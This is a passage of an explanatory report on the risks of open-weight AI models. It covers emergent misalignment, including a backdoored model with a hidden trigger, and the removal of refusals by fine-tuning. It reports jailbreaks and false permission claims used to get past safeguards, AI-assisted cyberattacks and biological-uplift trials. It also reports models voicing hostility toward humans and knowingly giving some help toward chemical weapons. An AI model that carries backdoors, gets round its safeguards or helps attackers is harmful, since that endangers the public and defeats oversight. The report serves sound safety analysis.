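Other researchers deliberately make models misbehave to study why it happens. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without disclosing it. None of the examples were about violence, politics or AI.

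The team then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. On eight chosen questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters showed the same effect more weakly, in about 5% of answers.

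A control experiment suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the same kind of code caused almost no misalignment. The team also trained a version that behaved badly only when the question contained a certain trigger. Someone testing it without knowing the trigger would have thought it was safe.

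Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone.

This research needs very little computing. If each of the 6,000 exchanges were 500 tokens long, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model would take less than half a chip-hour and cost a little over a dollar. The resulting models are hardly dangerous in themselves. A half-billion-parameter model that gives bad medical advice cannot run a cyberattack, and a criminal would prefer a model that follows instructions to one that is randomly hostile.

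Accidents are a more realistic concern. A small group could fine-tune a model on flawed data and publish it without noticing that it had become hostile. The experiments created some risk by showing that a hidden trigger works, but developers also learned from them what to look for.

### One group is enough

Even if every group judges carefully whether its work is safe to publish, one of them may still publish something dangerous. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this as the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone, the group most optimistic about the result effectively decides for all of them.

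Suppose ten groups have each made the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to release. If they judge independently,

chance that at least one releases it = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If each group independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing dangerous weights, the chance that at least one of fifty groups will do so is 99.5%. Other groups' caution cannot undo the mistake, because nobody can recall published weights.

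If the ten groups voted instead and released the model only when at least six agreed, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Real groups read the same papers and share blind spots, so their mistakes are not independent. The chance of a release by at least one of them is therefore below 65%, but the vote is also less reliable.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to companies that publish weights. There are fewer of these companies than small research groups, but each of their releases can matter much more. Putting decisions to a vote can also block useful work that most groups wrongly think is dangerous.

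### What research gains from open weights

Casper spends much of his talk on the dangers of open models, but he also says it is hard to overstate how much they benefit safety research and help spread power more widely. Some research is impossible without the weights. Betley and Evans's team could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, but customers cannot examine the model's internal calculations. Using open models, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a pattern in these calculations that accompanied the misaligned answers, and removing it reduced the misalignment.

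Large developers benefit from this work too. After a small team published the first emergent-misalignment paper, OpenAI followed up with a study of its own models and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

Open weights also let other people check a result years later. A developer can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, and then outsiders can no longer repeat an experiment on it. Testers don't need the developer's permission to study an open model, either. AISI and its American counterpart could measure how well GLM-5.2 attacks computer networks because Z.ai had published the weights.

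Defences for open models need testing by people who can alter the weights, since an attacker would do the same. Casper describes a joint project by AISI, Oxford researchers and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that began as a circle of volunteers. They removed much of the material on biological hazards from a model's training data. The model then resisted harmful fine-tuning about ten times as well as models with earlier defences added after training.

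## What can small groups with open models do in cyberattacks?

Small groups have used AI models to break into hospitals, government agencies and software companies, mostly through weaknesses the victims could have fixed. Most of the documented damage involved closed models, though open models can now do much of the same work. No small group is publicly known to have caused a catastrophe with either kind.

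### Kimi K3 in tests

The British and American AI institutes, AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for partial progress. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* counts 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program on the victim's computer. The other test was the simulated company network from AISI's earlier study, where a full attack takes 32 steps.

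The results come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into full attacks | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
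| Steps completed in the network | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Runs that completed the network | None | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 didn't reach the last stage on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. It could still succeed occasionally, because a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. The newer GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on ExploitBench when Anthropic tested it.

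Kimi K3 finished one of its ten runs in the simulated network, which again had no one defending it. The other nine ended at about step 15 on average. Ten runs are too few to estimate its reliability precisely, since a true success rate of 1% or 40% could plausibly have produced this result. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

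Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with any of this. The institutes tested the American models without their safeguards, as CAISI had in its earlier tests. The Next Web reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test. But closed models' safeguards can fail too. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject, and another non-profit, Far.ai, discovered hundreds of them when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI.

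The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than on general tests. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If that is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skills to open ones. But the explanation is speculative, and GLM-5.3's progress suggests any such delay can be short.

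### What attackers have done

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a single criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed a campaign it calls GTG-1002, in which a suspected Chinese state group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a few. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* reports Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

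Two other cases from 2025 involved open models. In one, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on LAMEHUG, malware that sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on Hugging Face and used the answers to explore computers and collect documents. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* links this use of Qwen2.5 to Fancy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. It was therefore a state operation rather than a small group's, and Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's access to the model.

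PromptLock, a prototype by researchers at New York University, showed that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough for a home computer, could write working parts of a ransomware attack on demand. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, before it was known to be a prototype. The researchers had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site while testing it, and it had no victims.

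Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media, and affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In another 2026 case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced an operator in Zhuhai, China, who had instructed an agent running on DeepSeek to choose and attack targets by itself.

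Four hacking groups that the security company CrowdStrike studied, all active between May and August, mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of AI logs that attackers accidentally exposed, describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to an uncensored one.

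| Who | Model | Open or closed | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal (2025) | Claude | Closed | Data theft and extortion at 17 or more organisations |
| GTG-1002, suspected Chinese state group (2025) | Claude | Closed | About 30 targets, a few breached |
| LAMEHUG, Russian state group (2025) | Qwen2.5 | Open, on Hugging Face | Ukrainian government targets; losses not public |
| PromptLock, university team (2025) | gpt-oss-20b | Open, self-hosted | None |
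| One hacktivist (2026) | Claude | Closed, on stolen keys | About 140,000 records, including political opinions |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (2026) | Claude | Closed, partly on stolen keys | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, and other thefts |
| One operator in Zhuhai (2026) | DeepSeek | Open, on DeepSeek's own service | Data from three organisations, all through manual attacks |
| Four groups studied by CrowdStrike (2026) | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Both | At least 15 Argentine health organisations breached, among others |
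| One Spanish-speaking attacker (2026) | An uncensored model | Probably open | A database of over 1,300 users |

The largest thefts in the table involved closed models. Only the university team is known to have run an open model on its own hardware, so self-hosting, the main worry about open weights, has played little part in the recorded attacks.

That may reflect how researchers find attacks more than what attackers do. Anthropic can search its own customers' conversations, but nobody can do this for a model on a criminal's server. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers Cisco Talos studied used mostly closed models, which is unsurprising because Talos worked partly from logs left by closed tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Unit 42 and CrowdStrike could see open models in use only because the attackers had left their servers exposed. In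 Unit 42's case, the agent had made the operator's files public by mistake. A more careful group with a self-hosted model might never appear in such a table.

### Why small groups still use closed models

Closed models are better, and criminals often don't pay for them. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that customers' programs use to access a model. Anthropic points out that a stolen key also helps hide the attacker's identity, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

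Researchers disagree about how much the safeguards on closed models hinder attackers. In most of the cases that Cisco Talos studied, attackers got help just by claiming to own the target or to have permission to test it. Claude at first refused to help a hacker attack Mexican government systems, but the hacker eventually got past its refusals and turned to ChatGPT for further help, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

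On the other hand, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused harmful requests and flagged an account it believes belonged to the Zhuhai operator, and that it then disabled the account. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed him towards DeepSeek. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 also says that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because its safeguards are weak and it is cheap to run. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase. TeamT5 has recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

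Refusals seem to be a smaller obstacle than losing an account, because a user can argue with a refusal but needs another account or key after a ban. Bans may matter less as open models improve. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike's four groups almost always used older models, and Anthropic found no attacks that used its strongest models. GLM-5.2 already performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, so a group that lost access to an older Claude model could probably carry on with an open one if it could afford the computing.

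For now, open-weight models probably do more to help attackers keep operating for longer than to expand what they can do. If closed services get better at catching criminals, more criminals will have a reason to switch to open models.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

None of the attacks in the table is known to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused $1 billion in losses. To cause that much harm, an attacker has to gain access, keep it for long enough, and reach either a very large number of victims or equipment that can hurt people.

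Models already replace much of the skill needed to break into computer systems. The least skilled of the groups CrowdStrike studied broke into government and private systems despite a limited grasp of basic security, by giving Claude Code 819 sets of instructions from public collections, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). Models can also help find new security flaws, which used to take specialists. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

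The Zhuhai operator's agent had less success with DeepSeek. It found 25,209 Chinese installations of a popular automation program, sampled about 100, checked about 40 and identified three with vulnerable versions. It got into none of them because the published attack code it had downloaded did not work with their settings. If three in every hundred were vulnerable, the full list would contain about 750 vulnerable systems, and an attacker who will take any victim needs only one whose settings let the code work. Unit 42 thinks the operator let the agent narrow its search to save on computing, which a richer attacker would not need to do.

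Anthropic claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but Cisco Talos found that how much AI helps attackers still depends largely on their existing skill. Novices in its logs built tools that worked poorly, and they could not fix them. One fairly inexperienced user had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding the right one. Skilled users built systems that carried out whole break-ins unattended.

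Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical, which may account for part of the disagreement. The kind of target matters too, because a model can make up for a beginner's lack of skill where standard methods work, but other targets still require someone who knows what else to try.

Whether attackers could keep their access is harder to judge from tests, because the simulated networks have no defenders. Thieves may not need access for long. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, one stolen credential led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Sabotage of physical equipment usually takes more preparation. The hackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks. Engineers restored the power within hours by operating equipment by hand.

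Agents especially help attackers reach more victims, because they can sort through unfamiliar systems much faster than people can. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. Later in the same operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The break-in reached an unusually large number of organisations because many customers trusted the same provider.

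There is very little evidence of small groups causing physical harm with AI. ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but they may have been exaggerating to extort money. A model can explain an industrial control system in general terms, but it is much less likely to have information about how a particular plant is wired, which safety devices would activate, or how its operators would respond.

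Financial catastrophe is easier to cause, even without AI. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments for much of the United States. The attack cost its parent company, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion that year. If lost business counts, a criminal gang has already crossed the billion-dollar line by attacking a company that many others depended on. Open models may help more groups attempt such attacks, but attackers who choose targets at random will rarely hit a company as important to others as Change Healthcare.

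### Attack and defence

Defenders benefit from the four to seven months before open models catch up only if patches reach vulnerable machines in time. For software that updates itself, such as Chrome, one patch from the manufacturer soon protects most users. For much other software, each organisation has to install the patch itself. According to SiliconANGLE, CrowdStrike found that in the first half of 2026, attackers began using newly published attack code within 48 hours in 88% of cases.

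If a hospital takes 30 days to install updates and attacks begin after two days, it is exposed for 28 days. Halving the installation time to 15 days still leaves it exposed for 13. Finding flaws faster doesn't help the hospital much unless it can also test and install updates faster. Once attackers are inside, agents often reach their goal in less than an hour, according to CrowdStrike, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning may be too late.

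Open models can help defenders investigate attacks. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j says Hugging Face used open models during the July break-in because it could not get access to closed ones that were capable enough. AISI notes that an open model run privately also sends no data back to its developer. Safeguards that refuse nearly every hacking task, as those on Claude Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's tests, could hinder someone investigating an attack.

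Cisco has released open models called Antares that search code for vulnerabilities. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who contrasted hospitals with ransomware gangs, is not persuaded that such defensive uses justify publishing models with dangerous abilities. Open models also help some defenders more than others. Hugging Face employs people who can run a server-class model during an emergency, but few hospitals do.

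Many of the weakest systems have no real defender. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says the four groups exploited common problems that nobody had fixed, and used no new techniques or previously unknown flaws. In its logs, Cisco Talos found a novice who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and a list of 814 file-sharing programs that an attacker could get into, most of them with the default password. Better models for defenders won't protect these machines if their owners don't know anything is wrong.

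## Do open models bring biological or chemical weapons within a small group's reach?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI models did not make beginners significantly more likely to complete the kind of work involved in making a virus. But the trial used models from mid-2025. There is less evidence about people with laboratory experience, and even less about chemical weapons.

### Why a few people could do so much harm

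A contagious disease passes from person to person without further effort by whoever released it. The number of victims therefore doesn't depend on the attacker's budget, which is why biological weapons are the usual example of a catastrophe that a few people could cause. Chemical weapons don't spread this way, so to harm more people, an attacker needs more of the substance and a better way to disperse it.

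Past biological and chemical attacks by small numbers of people have caused few deaths. In 1984, members of a religious commune contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with bacteria. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. If we count the serious injuries, that probably exceeds California's threshold for catastrophic harm. But Aum had trained scientists and spent millions of dollars, so it was not a small group in the sense used here, and its attempted biological attacks had no known victims. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, though some outside experts doubt this.

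A group that wants to cause an epidemic still has to complete several steps. It needs to know what to make and how, obtain equipment and materials (some companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences), do the laboratory work, and release the result in a form that infects people. If the steps are independent,

chance of success = knowledge × materials × laboratory work × release

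where each term is the chance of completing that step. Suppose the chances are 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. The group would then succeed one time in 500. A model that supplied all the missing knowledge would raise this to one in 250, and an even better model could add nothing more at that step. These numbers are invented, but they show why people argue about which step is hardest and whether models help with it.

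The formula also leaves out intent. Very few people want to start an epidemic, partly because they cannot aim it or keep it away from their own side.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory step directly. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with safety filters switched off.

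The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The main measure was how many finished the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

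AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner on average. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference, but it is unlikely to have made success more than about 2.6 times as likely. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

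The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect, because so few people succeeded. Its planners had assumed that 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

An attacker would face some difficulties that the participants did not, because the trial provided the laboratory and its materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. But a determined group could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and could study outside the laboratory, which the participants were not allowed to do.

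All the models in the trial were closed, but a small group can now download models of similar general ability. GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.2, which was newer than any model in the trial, and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash comes close to o3, one of the models the participants used. If these open models are also similar in biology, the trial is a better guide to how much open models can help beginners now than to how much the best closed models can.

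### Is laboratory skill still the barrier?

Many biologists think that beginners mainly lack tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising, such as how to avoid contaminating a sample or recognise unhealthy cells. The trial gives this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something. People who used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

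The strongest evidence on the other side comes from computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of tasks related to biological risk. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). One of the laboratory trial's researchers notes in a post published by METR (2026) that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

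These results show that models have made it much easier to get the necessary knowledge. They don't show that a beginner can do the laboratory work, because nobody in these tests had to handle a sample. Beginners using models saw a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks but no clear gain in finishing the laboratory work, which is the best reason to think that something other than information holds them back.

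The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that the lab work was hard for beginners in 2025, but a lack of manual skill may not always have been the reason. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the participants managed it without a mentor or AI. Far fewer succeeded in assembling DNA, where the AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those were mistakes of fact and analysis, so better models could correct them, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that already make fewer such errors.

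Trained biologists may also be a greater concern than beginners. Beginners often cannot tell when a model is wrong or what to ask next, whereas a trained biologist can discard a bad answer and use a good one. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why other researchers have reported larger benefits for trained scientists. A small group with one experienced biologist might therefore gain more from a model than a group of beginners, even though it needed less help. Few people have both the training and the wish to cause mass harm, but a group needs only one such member.

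For beginners using mid-2025 models, the laboratory trial is better evidence than any written test, and it suggests a modest effect. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and some trained participants would do much more to settle the dispute than another written test.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Because users can remove a published model's refusals, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model in August 2025. It first trained the model to stop refusing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

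They then trained gpt-oss to do better at biology by having it answer biological questions while using a web browser and rewarding good answers. The training material included public datasets, questions that OpenAI had developed with specialists, and laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. The researchers were imitating an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, which is far more than a small group has.

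OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of its o3 model that did not refuse requests, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the company's other biology tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

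OpenAI judged the added risk to be small for two reasons. First, the retrained gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, whose biology capability OpenAI rated below "High," the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Second, other open models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most tests, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). However, on one test of solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models both before and after the extra training.

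The comparison was not quite equal, because OpenAI did not retrain the other open models. If it had, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, though it had outside help with the tests.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, neither of which needed a million-dollar budget. A small group could copy part of this work cheaply. Because OpenAI spent so much, its study is a reasonable upper limit for gpt-oss in 2025, but a group with $10,000 might not fall far short of that limit.

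The reassuring result may not carry over to newer open models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent model as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The open model GLM-5.2 matched the general ability of a closed model released five months after ChatGPT Agent. If its knowledge of biology has kept up with its general ability, people can now download a model at the level where OpenAI applies extra safeguards. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued.

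### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Retraining can quickly undo refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start in *Deep Ignorance*, the joint project by AISI, Oxford researchers and EleutherAI mentioned earlier. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed.

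The filter first checked each document for words on a list. The stricter version deleted any document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8 to 9% of all documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small model trained to recognise dangerous biology, so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects, but performed about as well on general tests as the model trained on unfiltered data.

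O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, but filtering withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to bring it back by accident.

One of these retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at the $3 per chip-hour used earlier. This attack was a much tougher test than other researchers had used, but a small group could afford to run one dozens of times as long.

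The filtered models could also still answer questions about dangerous subjects well when given a passage that contained the answer. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped against this, but none of the defences held when an attacker combined retraining with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text could also read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but a model might still help someone connect facts from many papers.

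Their tests measured knowledge through short questions, not whether anyone could use it in a laboratory. The models were also small and weak by current standards. A larger model might work out some of what the filter removed, or learn it faster during retraining.

Filtering works only if developers remove the material thoroughly. OpenAI filtered some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues still found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved those datasets.

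Distillation may also weaken the protection that filtering provides. Anthropic reports that a model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities even when those answers contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over. The company has not published enough detail for outsiders to check the claim. If the claim is right, a developer could filter its training text carefully and still produce a model that reasons well about dangerous biology once someone supplies the facts.

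Filtering also affects only the models it is applied to. If even one strong open model has the knowledge, an attacker can use it instead.

### What a closed service can see

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, the source of several hacking cases in the previous section, also describes five uses of Claude that could support the development of biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, whose names and countries Anthropic withheld. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

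The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments were planned at a military research institute and could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't sell Claude. The platform's developers had built it to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

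In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. In the third case, Opus 5, a much stronger model, wrote a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

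The last two researchers worked on toxins, largely for medical purposes, and the filters mostly did not block them. Anthropic had designed those filters to keep beginners from making known biological weapons. The filters cannot reliably distinguish an expert making a medicine from one making a poison, because much of the work is the same.

None of this shows that Claude has helped anyone make a weapon. The scientists also had institutions, laboratories and often state funding, so their work is weak evidence of what a criminal cell could do. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

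The cases do show how much a developer can learn from its own service. One blocked request led Anthropic to a network of users, which it could ban and report to governments and other companies. If the same scientists had run an open model on their own machines, no filter would have blocked the request and no company would have had a record to investigate. The open model might have helped them less than Claude did, but nobody outside the laboratory would have known they were using it.

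Companies that run closed models can't see everything their users do either. The platform in the first case hid its users' questions by using a type of account for which Anthropic keeps no data, and resellers mixed many people's requests together. Once the platform sent a question to another company's model, Anthropic could no longer follow it. That company might have kept records, but a downloaded model would have left none.

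Tests showed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic still gave Opus 4 stricter protections at its release as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with only basic scientific training. The company says it can't rule out that its current models would meaningfully help sophisticated users too.

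Anthropic now thinks that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also wants to limit such access to trusted researchers. A developer can restrict access in this way only while it keeps the model's weights private.

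### Biological design models

Besides language models, this question involves specialised AI models trained on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. Some predict a protein's shape, and others propose new proteins or genetic sequences with properties the user wants. These models are important tools for scientists developing medicines and vaccines.

Many of these models are tiny. In 2022, a University of Washington team published ProteinMPNN, which designs proteins to fit a chosen shape. It has fewer than 2 million parameters and can run on an ordinary computer. A small academic group can therefore train and publish a useful model of this kind, but not a leading language model.

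Some biological models do take a lot of compute to train. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Nvidia and several universities released in 2025, has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest version took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, almost half as many as gpt-oss-120b. Its developers excluded the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, for much the same reason O'Brien and colleagues filtered their text.

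A design model gives the user a prediction or a list of candidates. The user has to know what to ask for, recognise which candidates might work, make them and test them, so for now these models mostly help experts. They might let experts design something more harmful than what exists in nature, whereas a language model is more likely to help less skilled people use known methods.

Agents could combine the two kinds of help. An agent might choose a design model, run it, interpret the results and explain them to someone who could not have used the model unaided. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that such combinations may have abilities that tests of either part would miss. The Forum, an industry body founded by large developers, also helped fund the laboratory trial with beginners. Experts have already begun to combine the two kinds of help. In one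 of Anthropic's five cases, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and then a system for designing new variants, with painkillers among the stated goals.

A small group could similarly combine an open language model with published design tools, but it would still have to make and test the designs. Better designs won't much help a group limited by its laboratory work, but a group with a good laboratory and a trained biologist could benefit.

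### Chemical weapons

The studies described so far tested biology almost exclusively, but there is some evidence that models can also help with chemical weapons. In 2022, a small American drug company reported that it had used a model for finding medicines to search for poisons instead. In less than six hours, the model listed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and others that it predicted to be even more toxic. The company made none of them, so nobody knows how many would have been as toxic as predicted.

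Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons in certain tests where they operated a computer. Anthropic considered the overall risk low but not negligible. With open models, a model's willingness to help matters less than whether that help lets a group complete a step it otherwise could not.

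For chemical weapons, that step is often physical. Aum Shinrikyo had chemists and its own production plant but still killed far fewer people than it hoped to. A model might have saved its chemists some time, but the cult would still have had to buy the ingredients, make the gas without poisoning its own members, and spread it through a crowd. Harming more people also takes more gas, so even a much better model would not let a small group cause harm on the scale of an epidemic.

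## What harm to society can be done with small models on ordinary hardware?

Fraud, sexual deepfakes, propaganda and help with ordinary weapons don't require a leading model. A model that runs on a gaming graphics card is already good enough for several of these, and people have used such models to make sexual images on a very large scale. Small models have probably added less to fraud and propaganda, where writing the message is rarely the hardest part. Armed groups seem to rely mostly on the large developers' services.

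### How much computing a harmful campaign takes

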